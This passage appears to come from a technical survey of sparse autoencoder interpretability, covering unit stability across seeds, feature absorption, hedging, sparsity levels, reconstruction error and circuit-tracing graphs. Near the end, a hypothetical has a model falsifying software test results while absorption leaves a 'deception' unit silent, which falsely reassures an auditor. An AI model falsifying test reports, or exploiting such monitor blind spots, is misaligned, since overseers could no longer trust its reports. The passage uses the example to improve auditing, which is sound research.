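Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that some finite group of ReLU units can isolate a concept if and only if no other data lie in, or come arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing all the concept's points. So no group can isolate a concept whose examples surround those of another. Even when a group can isolate a concept, the labels of its individual units may not name that concept.

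### Are the units canonical?

Some early SAE researchers conjectured that a wide enough dictionary would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues test this by asking whether the units are canonical, meaning unique (there is no alternative set), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by copying units into it from a wider one. One experiment did this with eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units. If a copied unit reduces the reconstruction error, the narrower dictionary was missing information. If it increases the error, the narrower dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new unit has to replace the old one rather than be added alongside it.

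Trying every combination would take too long, so the team sorted units by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They classed a unit as novel if its similarity to every unit in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. The 1,536-unit dictionary had 657 novel units compared with the 768-unit one, and adding all of them reduced the squared error by almost 10%. One novel unit fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest units in the narrower dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Widening a dictionary therefore adds new information as well as splitting old units.

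Stitching relies on a similarity cutoff, which is a judgement call because similarity varies continuously. The team used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for the Gemma 2 2B model. The test can show that a narrow dictionary is incomplete, but it can't show that a wide one is complete. A lower error also doesn't show that the new unit is a feature of the model, because in the two-cluster data, copying in a random unit could also lower the error by fitting noise.

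To test whether units are atomic, the team trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the unit directions of another SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, used about four of them per direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. It split the Albert Einstein unit into pieces for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a unit's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also closely resembled the units of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

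This shows that many unit directions share parts, but I think "not atomic" is a stronger claim than the test supports. The meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, which may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model could represent Einstein with a direction that overlaps with "scientist" because the two are related, and still use that direction as a single feature. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its pieces, like the original units, could be products of training. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE only reconstructs directions, and that nobody tested its pieces on activations or by intervening on the model.

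Leask and colleagues studied only two models, and their dictionaries were all narrower than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary widths and using whichever suits the task.

### Curved concepts

Curved concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, can also appear as many units. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to find that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. It reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation. Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the models calculate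 with the circle. GPT-2 Small also has clean circles, but it answers only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly.

A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. In the first, four units pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point exactly, using two at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this capture, because the same small group of units covers the whole shape. In the second, tiling, each unit covers only part of the curve.

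A short calculation shows why tiling can win. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let each active unit add λ to the loss. Capture has no error and costs 2λ. With n units spaced evenly around the circle and only the nearest one active, the average loss is

λ + ½ − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n)

With seven units, the loss from tiling is λ + 0.065. If λ is 0.1, that is about 0.165, compared with 0.2 for capture. With 28 units, the loss from tiling falls to 0.104. This fits the falling loss that Michaud and colleagues saw on circles, and it means that no single unit describes the whole circle.

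Real dictionaries seem to spread a concept across overlapping units, many of which fire for each point. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this dilution. In its tests of five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance kept rising well past the number of units needed for capture. Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some units for the final digit and others for the decade. The year 1987 might then get the labels "years ending in 7" and "1980s", which identify it but don't show that the model arranges years in order.

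How the units are arranged can matter for what the model does. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model uses a curve to represent the number of characters so far on the line. Families of units cover this curve, with each unit responding to one part of it, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left. A label for one unit could at best give an approximate character count. The step that produces the decision acts on the whole curve, so seeing it requires looking at the units together.

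Researchers can sometimes identify the units that together represent one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* grouped units by how often they fire together, which picked out the units for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping units by the similarity of their directions did not pick out these sets.

But activations that form a circle on a plot may not represent a continuous concept for the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B by moving an early-layer activation around it at constant speed. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, as expected if the days are seven separate states. Positions between days also don't seem to represent time of day, which would be a natural candidate for their meaning. Clock times shifted the activation by at most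 6.3 degrees, about as much as adding "very rainy" to the prompt, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation part of the way to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure.

Seven units might therefore describe weekdays better than one circle does. Many units for one concept can be an artefact in one case and correct in another, and we have to intervene on the model to find out which, because the shape of the activations isn't enough to tell.

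### What happens with another random seed

SAE training starts from random numbers, so researchers can train the same SAE twice with different seeds and compare the units. If the units were the model's own, we would expect both runs to find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the units were shared across seeds. Leask and colleagues found that 94% were shared between two 3,072-unit SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The studies differ in model, width and rules for what counts as a match, so neither figure can be taken as a general rate.

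The most detailed data come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, on the same data in the same order. For each unit in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depend on the design of the SAE:

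| Design | Average active units | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries are much more stable but reconstruct less of the activations. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK. Longer training improves stability, but the unstable share for TopK levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

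Unstable units mostly fire on surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and contribute little on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and still found a much smaller effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. This is reassuring about a dictionary's general picture of a model, but less so for an auditor interested in rare behaviour, because a unit that matters a lot on very few inputs would also have a small average effect.

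The directions of the unstable units are concentrated in a part of the space, called a subspace, that stays similar from seed to seed, so the instability isn't pure noise. For example, two runs might describe the same flat plane inside a larger space with different units, one with units pointing north and east and the other with units pointing north-east and south-east.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Curves can cause the same problem. If points are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE divides it into arcs, rotating all the arcs together leaves the loss unchanged, so nothing makes two seeds cut the circle in the same places.

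This doesn't prove that every unstable unit in a real model arises this way, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The shared subspace is also quite large. By their measure, the unstable units span the equivalent of about 60% of the activation's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so knowing the subspace narrows the possibilities only a little.

SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well without learning the same units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 50 million tokens was close to the reference, but only 29% of the units closely matched. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the units did.

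Stability doesn't prove that a unit belongs to the model either. The loss is the same in every run, so if minimising it produces a "blue square" unit once, it may well do so every time. Stability does depend on the model having learned something, since the share of stable units fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. A stable unit with a large effect on the output is a good candidate for a real feature, but it still needs testing.

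Martin-Linares and Ling looked for units that are both useful and persistent. They repeatedly trained a 65,000-unit Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, each time selecting the units that contributed most to next-token prediction and carrying their encoder directions unchanged into the next round. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 units. Because the encoder directions were fixed, persistence here means that a unit stayed useful, not that training found it again from scratch.

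### When do two explanations conflict?

Two dictionaries can split the same activation into different units, and if both reconstruct it exactly, their descriptions of it are compatible. Suppose the activation is (1, 1), where the first coordinate represents "blue" and the second "square". One dictionary encodes it as two units, "blue" and "square", each with activity 1, and another encodes it as a single "blue square" unit with activity 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so one can compute either code from the other.

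Real dictionaries don't reconstruct perfectly, and explainers usually read labels instead of codes, so one has to compare the claims. Zhang and colleagues make this easier by treating concepts and units as sets of inputs. "Comma" and "punctuation" are compatible because every comma is a punctuation mark, and "1980s" and "years ending in 7" are compatible because 1987 is both. If a token means Tuesday according to one dictionary's account and Wednesday according to another's, at least one account is wrong, because of either the unit or its label.

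Omissions are harder to interpret. Given the same harmful request, an SAE trained on chat might have an active unit for the coming refusal, while one trained on web text has active units only for bombs. The two results conflict only if someone takes the missing refusal unit to mean that the model isn't about to refuse. That doesn't follow, because the SAE may have no refusal unit, or a more specific unit may have activated instead (absorption).

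Accounts can also conflict over how the model works, even when their codes are interchangeable. "The model has a feature for blue squares" and "the model represents blue and square separately" make different predictions about the later layers. One test is to change the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which removes the blue, and check whether the model still treats the object as a square. If it does, the later layers can use the shape without the colour; otherwise, they may depend on the combination.

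The choice of dictionary also affects which intervention seems natural. Switching off a "blue" unit leaves the square in place, while switching off a "blue square" unit removes both. A researcher who switches off the combined unit might find that the model can no longer name the shape and conclude that it depends on the combination, even though the colour was irrelevant.

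## When does a unit stay silent although its concept is present?

A general unit can stay silent on cases that a more specific unit covers, which is called absorption. Silencing the general unit lowers the sparsity penalty and need not worsen the reconstruction, so it can lower the training loss. A silent unit is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent. Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but makes units mix several concepts.

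### Why silence lowers the loss

Absorption needs a hierarchy, a pair of features where the second occurs only when the first does. For example, the first could be "starts with S" and the second "is the word 'short'". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. The version here follows Shi and colleagues.

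Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1, standing for "starts with S" and "short". The activation h takes one of three values:

- 0, with probability p₀ (neither feature is present)
- w₁, with probability p₁₀ (only the first is present)
- w₁ + w₂, with probability p₁₁ (both are present)

The dictionary has two ReLU units and no offsets. A number δ between 0 and 1 determines what each unit responds to and what it adds to the reconstruction.

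| Unit | Responds to | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Specific | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0, each unit matches one feature. For other values of δ, we can go through the cases:

1. If h = 0, both units are inactive and the reconstruction is 0.
2. If h = w₁, the general unit has activity 1 and the specific unit has activity 0. The reconstruction is w₁.
3. If h = w₁ + w₂, the general unit has activity 1 − δ and the specific unit has activity 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

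The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the expected sum of the activities is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.3, this falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.4 at δ = 1, where the general unit is silent whenever both features are present.

Part of this saving is artificial, because at δ = 1 the specific unit's direction has length √2, and a longer direction needs less activity to make the same contribution to the reconstruction. If we fix its length at 1, the penalty at δ = 1 is 0.3 + 0.1 × √2, or about 0.44, which is still below 0.5. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for directions of length 1. It also covers TopK, which has no activity penalty but where full absorption frees one of the k places for a unit that can reconstruct something else.

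The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. The two directions are perpendicular, so the proof doesn't rely on superposition, and an SAE could still absorb features in a model with room for all of them.

As with the split punctuation units, the information is lost in the labels, not in the code. If two units are labeled "starts with S" and "short", and only the second is active, a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the first letter.

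Small trained dictionaries learn this solution. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four units on activations made from four features. It recovered all four when they were independent, but when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, it absorbed the general feature. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. With both features at strength 1, the general unit's activity was 0.22, and with the general feature at 0.75, it was 0. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general unit's activity fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

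### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, a task where anyone can check the right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ended in lines like "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation at the word itself. They trained a probe for each letter, then picked the SAE unit whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

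One unit in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 units and an L0 of 59 looks like a good detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", although a probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. A unit for the word "short" fires instead.

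The "short" unit carries the missing letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main unit's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Shi and colleagues switched it off, the model's score for "S" minus its average score for the other letters fell by more than 6, while no other unit's effect reached 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" unit, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the S component of a unit that nobody would label "starts with S".

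To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens where the probe found the right letter but every main unit for that letter was silent. They counted a case as absorption if a single other unit dominated the effect on spelling and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe got right. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Mean rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

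These rates could be too high or too low. The metric ignores general units that fire weakly and cases where several units share the absorbed feature, so Chanin and colleagues think the rates are probably underestimates. But they set the thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues point out that the study has no estimate of false positives. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

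The bigger limitation is that the rates cover only spelling, so we can't assume that a unit for a concept like refusal misses a third of its cases. At least one example involves meaning instead of spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on a four-layer model of children's stories. In the 300-unit dictionary, one unit fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-unit dictionary, the corresponding unit no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own unit.

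### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption causes a different fault. When a dictionary has too few units to represent two correlated features separately, it can reduce its error by mixing them into one unit.

An example with the same two features shows why. The probabilities are still p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.1, but there is only one unit, which encodes and decodes with the same direction of length 1. If that direction is exactly w₁, the reconstruction leaves out w₂ whenever both features are present, and the average squared error is 0.10. If the direction tilts about 17 degrees towards w₂, the error falls to 0.07. The best single unit is therefore a mixture, even though a unit for "starts with S" alone would be easier to understand. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this, because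 tilting towards w₂ doesn't make the unit fire on any more inputs.

Features that tend not to occur together cause the opposite error, where the unit for one has a negative component for the other. This could also silence a unit. If a unit for French poetry has a negative component for Harry Potter, a French poem about Harry Potter activates it less, perhaps not at all.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
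|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A general unit is silent on cases that a specific unit covers | One unit mixes correlated features |
| What causes it | The sparsity constraint | The reconstruction error |
| When it gets worse | As the dictionary widens | As the dictionary narrows |
| What it requires | One feature that implies another | Any correlation, positive or negative |

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old units' directions had moved along the new units' directions. If an old unit had been mixing in a feature that now has its own unit, the further training should remove that feature from the old unit. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 units or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the widest they tested. In a separate test with one added unit, the new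 unit fired on links to style sheets in web pages. As one would expect, the old unit that changed most was for an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

### The wrong number of active units

A dictionary of any width can also mix features if its sparsity level is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average, and trained SAEs at different sparsity levels (L0). The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the right features. At an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but at an L0 of 5, every unit was a mixture.

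An L0 of 5 (five active units on average) is too low to represent 11 features separately, so mixing correlated features reduces the error. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at the same L0, so they could reject a method that finds the true features.

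In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, simple classifiers restricted to a few units worked best when L0 was about 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too low. The targets of 10 to 150 in *Gemma Scope 2* would also be low by this standard, although those dictionaries are for different models.

But an L0 of 200 is probably not right for everything. In the first-letter study, the cleanest letter units came from dictionaries with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100. Units at lower values missed many words but rarely fired on wrong ones, while those at higher values caught more words but made more false alarms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some units and too low for others in the same dictionary. There may be no single correct value, so a reader who needs a particular unit should check that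 unit's misses and false alarms.

### Proposed cures

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to fix this. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first units in the dictionary alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest group contains only the general unit. If this unit is silent when both features are present, the group reconstructs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. This increase outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty unless the penalty is weighted heavily.

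Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 units and an L0 of 40. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and each letter needed one unit on average instead of three. But the dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

However, the smallest Matryoshka group is itself a narrow dictionary. If it contains only the general unit, the best direction leans towards the second feature, as in the one-unit example. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Since the two faults push the general unit's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. With the right weight, this worked almost perfectly on four artificial features. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger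 one beat both standard and Matryoshka training on several measures, but not all. They also show that a single weight can't always balance both faults for every feature.

Matryoshka SAEs have other limitations. Martin-Linares and Ling note that they are not guaranteed to learn the same useful units across training runs or sparsity levels. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka recovered less than a tenth of the features. Shi and colleagues point out that the method imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it.

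*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in more directly by assigning units to parents and letting a child unit fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 units, its dictionaries showed about as little absorption as Matryoshka ones and reconstructed activations better. The main drawback is a large number of dead units. The rule also creates a new reason for units to stay silent, because when a parent wrongly fails to fire, none of its descendants can fire.

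Units can also fire together without being meaningfully related. In one of these dictionaries, a unit for times such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever a unit for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time unit's activity in those cases was low and unrelated to time. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, but some pairs in their trees still fail this test.

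The third approach, from Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty computed over a batch of activations. It pairs each unit with the unit whose direction is most similar. For each unit in the pair, it squares the unit's activity on every activation in the batch, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The penalty is the sum of the two results, weighted by how similar the directions are.

Take a batch of ten activations in the same proportions as before, with three where only the first feature is present and one where both are. Fix all directions at length 1 and leave out the similarity weighting:

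| | General unit's activities | Specific unit's activities | Ordinary activity penalty | Penalty across the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 2 + 1 = 3.00 |
| Full absorption | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.15 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, while the new one favours the separate features. But the argument has a gap, because in this example the unweighted batch penalty falls slightly as absorption begins and rises only once δ passes about 0.37. Jin and colleagues report that the condition for their guarantee held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in trained dictionaries. They also report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. A possible drawback is that the model may represent two related concepts along similar directions, and the penalty cannot distinguish such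 a pair from a redundant one.

### Do trained dictionaries reach these solutions?

The derivations above show which solutions have a lower loss, but training may not find them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, using artificial activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, up to half of the features were nested, meaning that they occurred only when a partner did. Without nesting, about eight features were active at once. In theory, the best dictionary for a nested feature and its partner has a unit for their combined direction, as at δ = 1.

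None of the 200 trained SAEs contained a combined unit of this kind, and none recovered all the true features. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with units that matched neither solution. In a typical setting, the median feature's closest unit had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with ordinary small batches gave the same result.

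This weakens any argument that infers what a dictionary must contain from the loss alone, but it doesn't show that absorption is rare in practice. Plascencia used plain ReLU dictionaries with an activity penalty, and in most settings between a quarter and a half of the units were active at once. In the real dictionaries discussed here, it is usually well under 1%. Plascencia also tested for combined directions, not for whether general units went silent. The first-letter study doesn't depend on the theory, since it found the silent units and measured what replaced them. So absorption is a real fault with a plausible cause, but one has to measure how common it is in each dictionary.

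### What an inactive unit tells a reader

Suppose an SAE has a unit labelled "deception" that fires on 80% of the activations where the model is planning to deceive someone, and never fires otherwise. If deception is present in 1% of activations, an inactive unit lowers its probability to about 0.2%. If the misses are random, the unit's inactivity is therefore useful evidence that the model isn't planning to deceive anyone.

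With absorption, a unit's misses are concentrated in the cases that a narrower unit covers. Suppose a "deception" unit misses 20% of the cases where the model plans to deceive, and these are all cases where it plans to falsify software test results. The narrower unit that covers them might be labeled "test reports", since that is what its strongest examples have in common. An auditor reading the model's activations as it writes a test report sees "test reports" active and "deception" inactive, and feels reassured. But the deception unit never fires in this setting, whether or not the model is lying, so its silence is no evidence either way, and if the probability of deception was 1% before the auditor looked, it is still 1%.

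The unit's top examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because they show only where the unit fires. The auditor would need examples of deception from many situations, including test reports, to find where the unit fails to fire.

It also helps to check units other than the one labeled with the concept. If a probe gives a direction for deception, one can add up how much every active unit contributes along that direction. The same method would reveal the S component of the "short" unit. But anyone with such a probe could apply it directly to the activation, which also includes whatever the dictionary's reconstruction leaves out.

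## What is in the part that no unit explains?

The reconstruction error combines features that have no unit, structure that a sparse code represents poorly, and mistakes that the dictionary adds. A wider dictionary mainly reduces the error from features that have no unit. In one well-studied case, a dictionary with a million units still left about 22% of the variance unexplained. The error also affects what the model does, and its size is a poor guide to how large that effect is.

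Researchers often call the error "dark matter", but they use the term for at least three different quantities:

- the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)
- the share of influence on the model's output that passes through the error when someone traces a computation step by step
- the share of prompts for which such a trace gives no satisfying account of what the model did

As Shi and colleagues point out, these have different denominators, so one can't convert a figure for one into a figure for another.

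### What the error is made of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main tool was linear regression. For each dictionary, they looked for the matrix B and offset c that bring

B h + c

as close as possible to the error h − ĥ. They fitted these on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

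The two-unit dictionary from the first section ignores the third coordinate, so its error is always (0, 0, h₃). This is a linear function of the activation, so the regression would predict it perfectly. If a unit instead has a threshold of 1 and zeroes anything below it, the error is 0.9 at a strength of 0.9 and 0 at a strength of 1.1, a jump that no linear function reproduces. We would therefore expect directions missing from the dictionary to produce linearly predictable error, while the rest of the error is more likely to come from how the dictionary encodes the directions it has.

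The regression's R² (the share of variance it predicts) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries. The paper's summary of "about half" hides this variation. Errors were less predictable in wider dictionaries and in those with more active units. The R² is an average over coordinates with different variances, so it isn't exactly the predictable share of the whole error.

Predicting only the squared length of the error worked much better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. So one can often tell from an activation how large the dictionary's error will be, without knowing what the error contains. An estimate of its size could be a useful warning to someone reading the labels.

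To explain these results, Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which varies on most tokens and in many directions at once. The error then has three sources:

error = absent features + dense part + error introduced by the dictionary

The dense part is a problem even for a perfectly trained dictionary. If 200 independent directions all vary on every token, a code with 60 active units can't represent them all.

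There is some evidence that the predictable error and the remainder differ, though the measured differences are modest. When the team trained a new SAE on each, the one for the predictable error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its units scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. The team also tested the split on artificial data, adding known amounts of noise to mimic the dense part and the introduced error. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method didn't work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it depends on assumptions about what activations look like.

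### How the error shrinks with width

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of dictionaries with about 60 active units. Shi and colleagues give it as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the dictionary's width. Each eightfold increase in width roughly halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The second term is the natural estimate of the absent features, since it is the part that goes away as the dictionary learns more of them.

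One can split the constant further. The remainder, which the regression can't predict, stayed about the same at every width in this layer. In the dictionary with 16,000 units, it was about equal to the predictable error, which puts it at roughly 0.16. The last two columns below are rough estimates based on this.

| Width | FVU | Absent features | Predictable error that stays | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
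| about 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| about 131,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| about 1 million | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

By this curve, an FVU of 0.20 would take about 16 million units and 0.19 about 850 million.

It is tempting to conclude that 18.6% of the variance is beyond the reach of any dictionary, but nobody has shown this. The constant is the value that the curve approaches at infinite width, and the measurements stop at about a million units. Other curves fit the same values. For example,

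0.372 · W^(−0.04) + 12.8 · W^(−0.555)

also gives 0.31, 0.25 and 0.22 at the three widths, but it has no floor. It falls below 0.186 at just under 40 million units, and at a billion it predicts an FVU of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the original fit. I chose this curve to make the point, but a slow term like its first one is not far-fetched. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which had earlier found a similar constant, also trained dictionaries on pure Gaussian noise. According to Shi and colleagues, the error there fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 Small. A part of the activation that resembled noise would look almost constant over any practical range of widths.

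The claim that the remainder stays flat as dictionaries widen is also an extrapolation. The remainder stayed flat in the middle layers of both Gemma models, but it fell somewhat in some other layers.

Wider dictionaries also tend to fail in the same places as narrow ones. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a much larger dictionary's squared error well. The prediction got worse as the difference in width grew, but it stayed good overall. So if one dictionary does badly on a passage, a wider one of the same kind is unlikely to help much.

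### Error nodes in a circuit graph

Researchers use transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced, to trace how a model gets from one activation to the next. Because a transcoder's units replace an MLP's nonlinear step, researchers can calculate how much each unit contributes to units in later layers.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, where a unit reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

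a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ r_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = the sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here r_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activities of that layer's units, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. Putting these estimates in place of every MLP gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model and a transcoder with 10 million units, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The team left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.)

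Half is too low for studying individual prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each one and freeze the attention patterns. The local model adds the reconstruction error back to each estimate, which restores the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. This produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the possible output tokens and the errors, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.

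The local model's output matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes add whatever the units fail to reconstruct. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A reader can see how it affected later units, but not what caused it or what it represents.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is roughly the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only the influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. In a three-step chain where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

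| Transcoders for the 18-layer model, 10 million units in total | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

With the better method, 39% of the influence still comes through error nodes. The same transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, so it matters which measure someone quotes.

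Most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 seems to come from shorter paths, as Shi and colleagues suggest. A rough calculation supports this: 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, and 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60. Each step is explained only slightly better, but there are fewer steps at which something can be lost. Shorter paths help if the model really takes them, and Ameisen and colleagues give an example where it may not. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph shows units for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapses the repeated Copenhagen steps into the first layer, so it doesn't show this exchange.

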